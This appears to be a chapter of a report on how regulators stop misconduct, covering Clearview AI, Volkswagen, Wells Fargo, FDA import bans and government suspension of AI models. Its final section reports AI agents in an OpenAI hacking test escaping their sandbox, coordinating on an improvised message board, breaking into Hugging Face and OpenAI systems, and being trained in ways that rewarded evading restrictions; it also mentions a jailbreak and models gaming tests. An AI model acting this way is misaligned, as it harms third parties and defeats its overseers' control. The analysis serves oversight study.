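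### Clearview AI and fines nobody can collect

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. It has no office in the EU and therefore no lead authority there, so each country's regulator could act alone, and several did.

| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
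| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the earlier order | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

These penalties total nearly €96 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop processing people's data without a legal basis. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, said the company was ignoring the EU's decisions and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Dutch regulator had already said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Managers may be easier to reach than the company's bank accounts, because they might want to travel to Europe.

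Clearview did contest a £7.5 million fine in the UK. A tribunal overturned it in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining arguments.

American plaintiffs got much further. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the US. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview didn't have the cash to pay them. Admati and colleagues suggest a similar approach for companies that can't afford a fine.

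At that valuation the company was worth about $225 million. The EU penalties would have taken more than 40% of that, a far larger share than most fines in earlier cases. But if a company expects never to pay, its expected penalty is close to zero, however large the fine.

Clearview was an American company from the start and no lenient authority approved its conduct in Europe, so its case is not jurisdiction shopping. It had nothing in Europe that regulators could seize and little business there to lose. Large AI developers are much more exposed to European regulators, since most have offices, staff and paying customers there.

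### xAI's turbines on both sides of a state border

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, needed more electricity for its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, than the local grid could quickly supply. It brought in gas turbines, which emit pollutants that contribute to smog. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 at its first site in 2025, none with an air permit. The county health department said that temporary turbines didn't need one for their first year. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15.

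xAI then bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border, to power a second data centre on the Memphis side. Mississippi officials also treated the first turbines there as portable equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has challenged the turbines at both sites.

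xAI's case meets some of the conditions for jurisdiction shopping. The company had a real choice of site, and it could use electricity generated under Mississippi's rules to run computers in Tennessee. Mississippi also had plenty to gain, since its governor promoted the project as an investment of more than $20 billion.

There is no evidence yet that xAI crossed the border to find a more lenient regulator. The Tennessee authority had already accepted much the same exemption, so crossing offered little extra leniency. The Southaven site was also an obvious practical choice because it was a former power plant close to the new data centre. The federal Clean Air Act applies in both states, and either state's regulator could have interpreted it more strictly. So far, the record better supports the view that both authorities were lenient than that xAI was escaping a strict one. Internal documents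 like Countrywide's could change that conclusion.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

If Congress overrides California's AI law, AI companies can escape it without leaving the state. Asking Congress for an override is lobbying by the definition above, but the result can be similar to choosing a regulator, since companies end up with a different overseer or none.

Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt to override state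 AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A more limited bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

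Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Until Congress passes one, state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the states change them.

In the bank examiner study, federal examiners were stricter than state ones, but they were applying a federal standard that already existed. If Congress overrides state AI laws without replacing them, there will be no stricter federal examiner to take over, so the study doesn't support that kind of override.

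This happened in finance when a 1996 federal law stopped states from overseeing private sales of securities. Those sales later included many of the complex mortgage investments at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Denise Voigt Crawford, a Texas securities regulator, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the law had kept states from taking preventive action. It is impossible to know whether the states would have acted if they had kept their authority.

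### Private regulators that compete for clients

Some proposals for AI would deliberately let companies choose their regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) suggests that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would presumably be a customer.

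Governments struggle to write technical rules as quickly as AI changes, and leaving the rules to industry lets companies make decisions that affect everyone. Under the proposal, private regulators could pay for skilled staff and would have a reason to invent better ways of monitoring AI. Governments would audit the regulators and could refuse or withdraw their licences.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of private AI regulation. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by its users. Government could license several such bodies, which would compete on cost, standards and methods. Ball says the plan includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

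Both plans would create most of the conditions for jurisdiction shopping. The developer would choose its regulator, the government would recognise that regulator's decisions, and the regulator would want the developer's business. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that governments could recognise one another's private regulators, so a lenient regulator might serve clients in many countries. Gujarat's pollution auditors had similar incentives before the reforms and left most violations out of their reports.

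Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the financial crisis, when they were paid by the companies whose investments they rated. Clayton Holdings checked samples of the mortgages that banks were packaging into securities. Its former president, Keith Johnson, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had offered the agencies data on loans that failed the checks. He said they thought the data were "great" but didn't want them, because lower ratings would have lost them business. Johnson was trying to sell a product, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but the agencies did have the incentive he described.

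This system therefore depends on whether the government can spot a lenient private regulator. It can do so more easily when the outcome is common and easy to count, such as the number of fraudulent payments a bank's AI system approves. Rare catastrophes make it much harder. Suppose a private regulator oversees five developers for ten years. If lax oversight leaves each developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 95% chance that none will happen in that time. If strict oversight cuts the annual risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.5%, so the government would probably see a clean record in both cases.

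For these risks it would have to judge the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to supply. It could also repeat a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat, and assign developers to private regulators instead of letting them choose. Assignment would weaken the pressure to please clients, but also the competition that is supposed to make private regulators efficient. It would be especially difficult under Ball's voluntary version, because a developer that disliked its assigned regulator could decline to take part.

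Withdrawing a careless regulator's licence could help more if all its clients lost their legal protection at the same time, because developers would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator. But a government might hesitate to use this threat against a regulator that oversaw several of the country's largest AI companies.

### Whether access to a large market is enough

The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so an American developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have the same duties in Europe. Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the EU's influence on companies elsewhere the "Brussels effect", argues that rules tied to consumers are hard to escape because the consumers stay where they are.

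The company can still leave the market. If a developer of Anthropic's size earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and half of that was profit, leaving would cost it about $6.8 billion a year, so it would accept almost any ordinary compliance cost to stay. If it earned only 1% of its revenue there, leaving would cost about $340 million, and a rule that cost much less to follow could drive it out. Clearview had no European customers, so it had almost nothing to lose by leaving.

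A developer can also stay in Europe but offer less there. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its AI models in the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. Withholding a model can protect Europeans from harms that come from using it themselves, such as bad medical advice. It does much less to protect them from someone elsewhere who uses the model to plan a cyberattack on a European hospital, and people can download an open-weight model anywhere.

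A large market therefore removes most of the reason to move a headquarters abroad, but a company may still try to choose among the authorities inside that market. Ireland's role under the GDPR shows why it matters who enforces a rule as well as whom it covers. The AI Act removes the choice of authority for general-purpose models by making the Commission their only enforcer, but this leaves nobody else to step in if the Commission is slow or gives way to political pressure.

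## Orders that stop conduct, and why they are used sparingly

A regulator still needs an order that stops the misconduct. In many of the cases so far, the firm could keep profiting from a violation while it argued about it. Volkswagen lost that advantage in 2015, when US regulators threatened to keep its next diesel models off the market. It admitted cheating on emissions within weeks. Many regulators can issue such orders, but they use them cautiously, often because the orders would hurt customers as well as the firm.

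### Volkswagen's missing certificates

A carmaker can't sell a new car in the US without a certificate of conformity from the EPA for that model year. To get one, it has to submit test results and describe any device that changes how the emissions controls work. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approvals. The Justice Department set out these rules in the statement of facts in Volkswagen's guilty plea.

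The official emissions test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma. Some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. The company therefore had evidence of the misconduct well before it sold the first of these cars in 2008.

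Outsiders got evidence in March 2014, when West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to 35 times the emissions limit. CARB and the EPA asked for an explanation. For about 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems and offered false fixes, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the cars in the US over roughly seven years. At that average rate, it would have sold about 120,000 during those 18 months.

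The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. The rest of this account comes from the Justice Department's indictment of six employees, which contains allegations, not court findings. Volkswagen's executives received a briefing on 27 July 2015. On 18 August, hoping to get the 2016 models certified, employees approved a script for continuing to hide the software at a meeting with CARB. At the meeting the next day, one employee disobeyed instructions and told officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, 38 days after the briefing.

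The truth came out only partly because of the threat, which at first led to another lie. It also came out because one employee refused to go along with that lie, and because CARB's own tests had made the excuses harder to believe.

But the threat made delay less useful to Volkswagen. Until then, the company could keep selling cars while regulators were unsure what was wrong, just as Covis could keep selling Makena. Without a 2016 certificate, Volkswagen would not be able to sell the new cars until it satisfied regulators that they complied, so the regulators didn't have to prove in court that it had cheated.

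Suppose each car earned a profit of $2,000. At average sales of about 6,900 a month, a month of stalling would have brought in about $14 million before the threat. Once the EPA withheld the certificate, a month of stalling would cost the company the same amount. The loss would start immediately, so the company couldn't shrink it by delaying payment the way DuPont did.

The EPA then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which halted their sale, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). Volkswagen agreed to the $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties more than a year later, so paying them can't have caused the halt.

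Withholding approval had much less effect on the cars already on the road. Owners could still legally drive and resell them, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. California rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan in January 2016, and regulators did not approve a fix for the 2015 models until January 2017, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A settlement announced in June 2016 dealt with most of the cars, at a cost of $14.7 billion.

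The approval process had also failed to stop Volkswagen's cheating for seven model years before it worked. Regulators certified the cars based on a test that their software could detect. After Volkswagen admitted the cheating, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, and a later settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with portable equipment.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

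The Federal Reserve used a different kind of order against Wells Fargo, whose employees, to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to make its board more effective, improve its compliance and risk controls, and have an outside firm review the work. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order lasted until March 2026, when the bank had completed two outside reviews and the Federal Reserve accepted that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). So the Federal Reserve first checked that Wells Fargo had made the changes and later checked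 that they worked, which regulators often neglect to do.

A growth cap becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. If Wells Fargo had grown by 4% a year without the cap, it would have had about $2.6 trillion in assets by mid-2025, $650 billion more than the cap allowed. At a 1% annual return, that extra $650 billion would have earned about $6.5 billion a year, 35 times the 2016 penalties. The bank could reduce this cost only by completing the required fixes sooner.

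The best evidence that the cap worked is that Wells Fargo met conditions checked by the Federal Reserve and outside reviewers. When the order ended, the bank had no public consent orders outstanding for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) notes that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. It is hard to say how much the cap achieved by itself, because these factors may also have contributed and no similar bank went through the same process without a cap.

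The bank also continued to face penalties and cases while the cap was in place. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed examples, including a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019 and a $35 million fine from the SEC. Some of these are weak evidence against the cap, since the practice behind the insurance settlement had ended before 2018. But the cap worked by giving executives a reason to repair the controls. It limited the bank's size and left its existing business running, so it couldn't directly stop an employee or department from mistreating a customer.

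The cap also let Wells Fargo's customers keep their accounts and loans, whereas closing the bank would have harmed them and probably other banks. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve was able to relax the cap, without removing it, so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses.

### Escalating penalties and extra inspections

Most violations are too small to justify withholding approval or capping a company's growth. A regulator can still penalize a continuing violation more heavily than a first one. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA designates serious and repeat offenders as "high priority violators", which face more scrutiny and higher fines until they fix the problem.

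*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the effect of this escalation. In its model, each plant decides when to invest in pollution controls, knowing that its record affects how the regulator will treat it. According to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*, the data covered 107,705 plants. The model predicts that if the regulator ignored each plant's record and total fines stayed the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage unchanged, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%, to about six times their actual level.

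An example shows why. A plant with a faulty filter will exceed the limit this year, and again next year unless the company spends $100,000 to repair the filter. The table compares three schedules of fines.

| | $60,000 each time | $110,000 each time | $10,000, then $110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's cost if it repairs the filter after the first violation | $160,000 | $210,000 | $110,000 |
| Company's cost if it never repairs the filter | $120,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
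| Cheaper choice | No repair | Repair | Repair |
| Fines the company pays | $120,000 | $110,000 | $10,000 |

Both the high flat fine and the escalating one get the filter repaired, but the flat fine takes eleven times as much money from a company that responds as the regulator wants. Companies fight large fines harder, and a judge may not want to impose one for a first violation that could be an accident. With escalation, the regulator rarely has to collect the largest fine.

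The percentages come from a simulation, not an experiment in which some regulators gave up escalation, so they depend on companies planning ahead roughly as the model assumes. Escalation also works only if the regulator can still try a tougher measure after a milder one fails, which is why Baldwin and Black doubt that it suits potentially catastrophic risks.

The second study is the Gujarat inspection experiment, which covered 960 plants. Duflo and colleagues doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants and saw little improvement in compliance. The extra inspections did raise detection. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants with extra inspections became more than twice as likely to be cited for violating pollution standards.

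When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to pollute most. These could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring could still help.

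The extra inspections changed little because they mostly turned up violations too small to punish. An AI regulator that doubled its model evaluations could get the same result if it had no penalty ready for what it found.

### Banned factories and exempted drugs

Regulators use stopping orders less than their effectiveness would suggest, and the FDA's import bans are a good example of why. The agency can bar a foreign factory from shipping drugs to the US, which should put as much pressure on a drug maker as a missing certificate puts on a carmaker.

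In 2022 three FDA inspectors spent two weeks at a Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India, and found dangerous failures in how it made drugs. The FDA banned the factory's exports to the US late that year but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. ProPublica revealed the exemptions in 2025 after a 14-month investigation. It found that the FDA had exempted drugs from more than 20 banned factories since 2013. The exemptions covered more than 150 drugs or their ingredients, including antibiotics, chemotherapy drugs and epilepsy treatments.

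The FDA said it wanted to prevent shortages of essential medicines, which is a serious reason. A cancer patient may be worse off with no chemotherapy than with a drug from a poorly run factory. A supporter of the exemptions said the agency had to "deal with the hand we were dealt", according to Radio Free's *Seven Things to Know About ProPublica's Investigation of the FDA's Secret Gamble* (2025), a repost of ProPublica's summary.

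In the 2000s, as brand-name drugs became more expensive, the FDA approved hundreds of generic drugs from foreign manufacturers that its inspectors already knew had been in trouble. Patients got cheaper medicines, but the approvals helped make the country dependent on factories that the FDA might later need to shut out.

The FDA's use of the exemptions is harder to defend. ProPublica found that the agency didn't regularly test the exempted drugs or actively look for reports of harm, and that it kept the exemptions largely hidden from doctors and patients. Intas, another manufacturer with exemptions, said that outside experts had overseen its exempted drugs and that the drugs had been tested for safety. When the FDA returned to Sun's factory in June 2025, it found almost the same failures that inspectors had recorded 11 years earlier. ProPublica reported that the agency kept both the ban and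 the exemptions in place. Sun had lost many of the factory's US sales but could still sell some of the drugs that Americans could least easily replace, which probably weakened the pressure to improve.

### A bank that prosecutors did not charge

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that weak controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its US bank. HSBC had also handled payments that broke US sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. No executive faced criminal charges in the US over the laundering.

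US prosecutors said openly that they had considered the damage a conviction might do. A bank convicted of money laundering faces a hearing on whether it should lose its US charter. Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that HSBC would almost certainly have lost its charter if prosecutors had charged it, and that this could have destabilised the banking system. British officials had sent the US similar warnings. In 2016 Republican staff of a House committee reported that senior Justice Department officials had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute HSBC.

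Prosecutors had in mind the precedent of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. Tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

But later cases suggest that a bank can survive a conviction. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to US crimes in 2014 and stayed in business. Before the pleas, prosecutors had discussed the consequences with bank regulators. The comparison isn't exact, because neither bank pleaded guilty to money laundering and so neither faced the same hearing on its charter. The cases do show that, if prosecutors prepare, they can convict a bank without it losing its licence.

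They could also have asked for something between a settlement and closure. A growth cap like the one on Wells Fargo would have hurt HSBC's shareholders without cutting off its depositors. HSBC did have to accept an independent monitor, who checked its controls throughout the agreement. That was a real constraint, but it probably cost the bank far less than a growth cap would have.

### Reducing dependence before an order is needed

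Stopping a firm can hurt people who did nothing wrong, sometimes more than the misconduct does. A regulator that ignored this would occasionally do great harm. But if regulators hold back for this reason as a general rule, they give the most protection to the firms that are hardest to replace, whatever those firms have done, and they give every firm a reason to become hard to replace.

The usual reply is that the size of the harm depends on what the regulator did beforehand. Suppose a badly made drug does 10 units of harm a month. If it becomes unavailable, the shortage causes patients 30 units of harm a month until another factory can replace it. The table shows how much harm the regulator prevents over 24 months, minus the harm from any shortage.

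| Decision | Replacement takes 12 months | Replacement takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the drug at once | −120 | 150 |
| Exempt it until the replacement arrives, then ban it | 120 | 210 |
| Exempt it for the whole 24 months | 0 | 0 |

If a replacement takes a year, an immediate ban prevents 240 units of harm but causes 360 through the shortage. If the regulator has already found a second supplier that needs only three months, the shortage causes 90 units and the ban is worthwhile. An exemption does better in both cases, provided it ends as soon as the replacement is ready.

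An exemption with no end date lets the conduct that the order was meant to stop continue. It can also keep new suppliers out, because a competitor has little reason to invest while the banned factory is still supplying the market. The regulator may have to promise a new supplier that the exemption will end on a fixed date, or pay that supplier to have capacity ready.

Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, asked whether the FDA would prevent shortages by finding other manufacturers and improving practices across the generic drug industry. The FDA can sometimes find other suppliers. ProPublica reported that Intas never shipped some of its exempted drugs because, according to the company, the FDA had done so.

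Preparation costs money, however, especially if it means maintaining factories that may stand idle. A plan can also go unused. After the 2008 crisis, governments required large banks to plan how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had such a plan but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, partly out of concern for financial stability. A backup is more credible if customers have already tested it.

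### Which AI powers resemble a withheld certificate

For an AI model, the most useful question about any power is what happens to the model while the developer and the government disagree.

| Power | When it applies | The model during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| EU interim measures | Before or after release, if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach | Can be off the market |
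| EU request to withdraw a model | After release | Stays available until the provider complies |
| Illinois's independent audits | While the developer operates | Stays available |
| California and New York penalties | After a violation | Stays available |
| US framework for early government access | Before release, if the developer agrees | The developer can release it |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | After release | Access suspended |

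None of these works like the EPA certificate that Volkswagen needed. No major AI law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to get approval before every release. The EU's interim measures come closest, but the Commission has to act first and show an apparent breach, whereas the EPA could withhold the certificate.

The American measures leave more decisions to developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps its promises, but a failed audit doesn't automatically block the release of its next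 model.

On 12 June, however, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

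Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases of advanced models.

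Anthropic stood to benefit from this argument, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The government issued the order with little such process. It published no evidence beforehand and held no hearing, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger was real.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned with new safeguards on 1 July. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. If the earlier safeguards were that strong, the suspension may have been a mistake, although the government could have had evidence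 it didn't share.

The episode shows that a government can get a model taken offline within about a day and that a short suspension is survivable. It also shows how imprecise a power can be when it was created for another purpose. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the order applied to people based on their nationality, not what they did with the model. It could have kept some of Anthropic's own engineers from working on a fix.

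The US government used a gentler method with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A request at the time of release resembles withheld approval if the developer feels unable to refuse. But a developer can't easily appeal an informal request, and the public can't easily tell what the government wanted.

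Withholding approval would also work only if the tests were good. Volkswagen passed an official test for years because its cars' software recognised the test, and an AI developer that knew the questions could do something similar. One safeguard is the European Commission's power to make a provider switch off logging, which can help keep the questions secret. Another would be to check how the model behaves with ordinary users, much as cars can be tested on the road.

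### When customers and governments rely on a model

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic disabled it. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before. Suspending a model that people had built into their work over two years would have been much more disruptive.

AI companies are encouraging that kind of use. Anthropic has announced partnerships with Tata Consultancy Services, which will build products on Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector, and with DXC Technology, which plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. These deals may make the customers more efficient, but they also mean that a regulator considering a withdrawal would have to ask how it would affect payments or flights.

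A withdrawal does more harm when customers take longer to switch. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can change to a competitor in minutes, but a hospital that has tested a system on its own records may need months to test another. As in the drug example, the regulator's choice could depend more on that delay than on how dangerous the model is.

Governments have a further problem because they are customers as well as regulators. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Low introductory prices are a common way to win customers, but an agency that reorganises its work around a model will find it harder to support withdrawing that model. No government is publicly known to have left a dangerous model in use for this reason. The June suspension suggests that security concerns can make officials act quickly, at least against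 a new model.

Regulators can reduce this dependence while it is still small. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks must plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. AI regulators could ask hospitals and public agencies for the same kind of plan, and require them to run part of their work on a second model from time to time. Developers could keep an earlier model available for customers to return to. An earlier model wouldn't help if it had the same fault, and two companies' models may also share weaknesses.

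An order can also restrict new users before it restricts existing ones. A regulator that found a moderate risk in a model could bar the developer from signing new customers for it until the developer fixed the fault. The developer would lose more business each month, as Wells Fargo did, but a hospital already using the model could keep using it. This would be too weak for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since one existing user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

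### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, seeking a much broader order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as executives' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

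The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to practices including building superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

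This route avoids one of the biggest obstacles in the earlier cases, because plaintiffs don't need a regulator to act first. *Heckler v. Chaney* makes it hard to force a US agency to enforce the law, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits where state law allows them. Courts can also order the companies to produce documents, which is how the public learned what DuPont knew about PFOA.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and a risk of future catastrophe isn't such a loss. The plaintiffs must also show that developing these models is unlawful or unfair, although California's own law on advanced AI permits it on certain conditions. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but they don't prove that any particular model is unsafe.

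A judge would also have to consider who else the order would hurt. It would apply only to new models, so it would cause less immediate disruption to hospitals and businesses than withdrawing the models they already use. But people would lose the benefits of better models, perhaps including new medicines. The order would also bind only five companies, so other developers, including those in China, could continue. A temporary order against one model with a demonstrated fault would be easier for the court to justify and supervise, though it wouldn't address the plaintiffs' concern that the whole industry is moving too fast.

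## Warnings inside an AI company: OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

A developer can stop its own model without a court order. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had evidence that models they were testing had broken their restrictions, but on 27 June on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

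The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They ran as agents, so they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal".

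### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who had evidence | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
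| 5 July | Incident responders | Took a compromised internal service offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that an intruder had entered its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated a new alert and began stopping ExploitGym tests |
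| 20 July | Both companies | Linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

The breach began about 46 days after the internal team first saw forbidden internet access and 14 days after the June alert. It ended a week before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, so OpenAI's response can't have ended it. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and those attacks continued until 19 July.

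Some accounts leave out the June alert, which reached the response staff, and so give the impression that nobody noticed anything in time. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote, perhaps accurately, that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test and that the company learned of the breach a week late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the June alert and the sighting in May.

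OpenAI made the connection with help from Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken longer to work out what its models had done.

### Why the June alert didn't end the test

On 27 June the monitoring tool produced a signal, which staff traced to a particular test within OpenAI. Nobody had to prove a violation in court or negotiate with another company, but the process still failed at the decision to act.

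It is less clear who could have made that decision. The on-call staff "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else may have had the final say. After the incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, so this was probably not clear to everyone beforehand.

The internal team had seen an agent use the message board in May, and the on-call staff had found the board again in June. But when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, which responders repaired. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained access to the internet.

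The two-day stop was not enough, because OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the weakness it had found, without understanding why its models kept looking for weaknesses. The Federal Reserve was stricter with Wells Fargo, which had to show it had repaired its controls before it could grow again.

A stop in May might have achieved more than one in June, because an earlier investigation could have led OpenAI to correct its training as well as the software. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting around their restrictions, and the model behind most of the intrusion was in training during this period.

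Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full review of the June decision. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate, but Forlini reported that their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. The two groups received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning from that week. OpenAI's own report is therefore the main evidence about who knew what in May and June.

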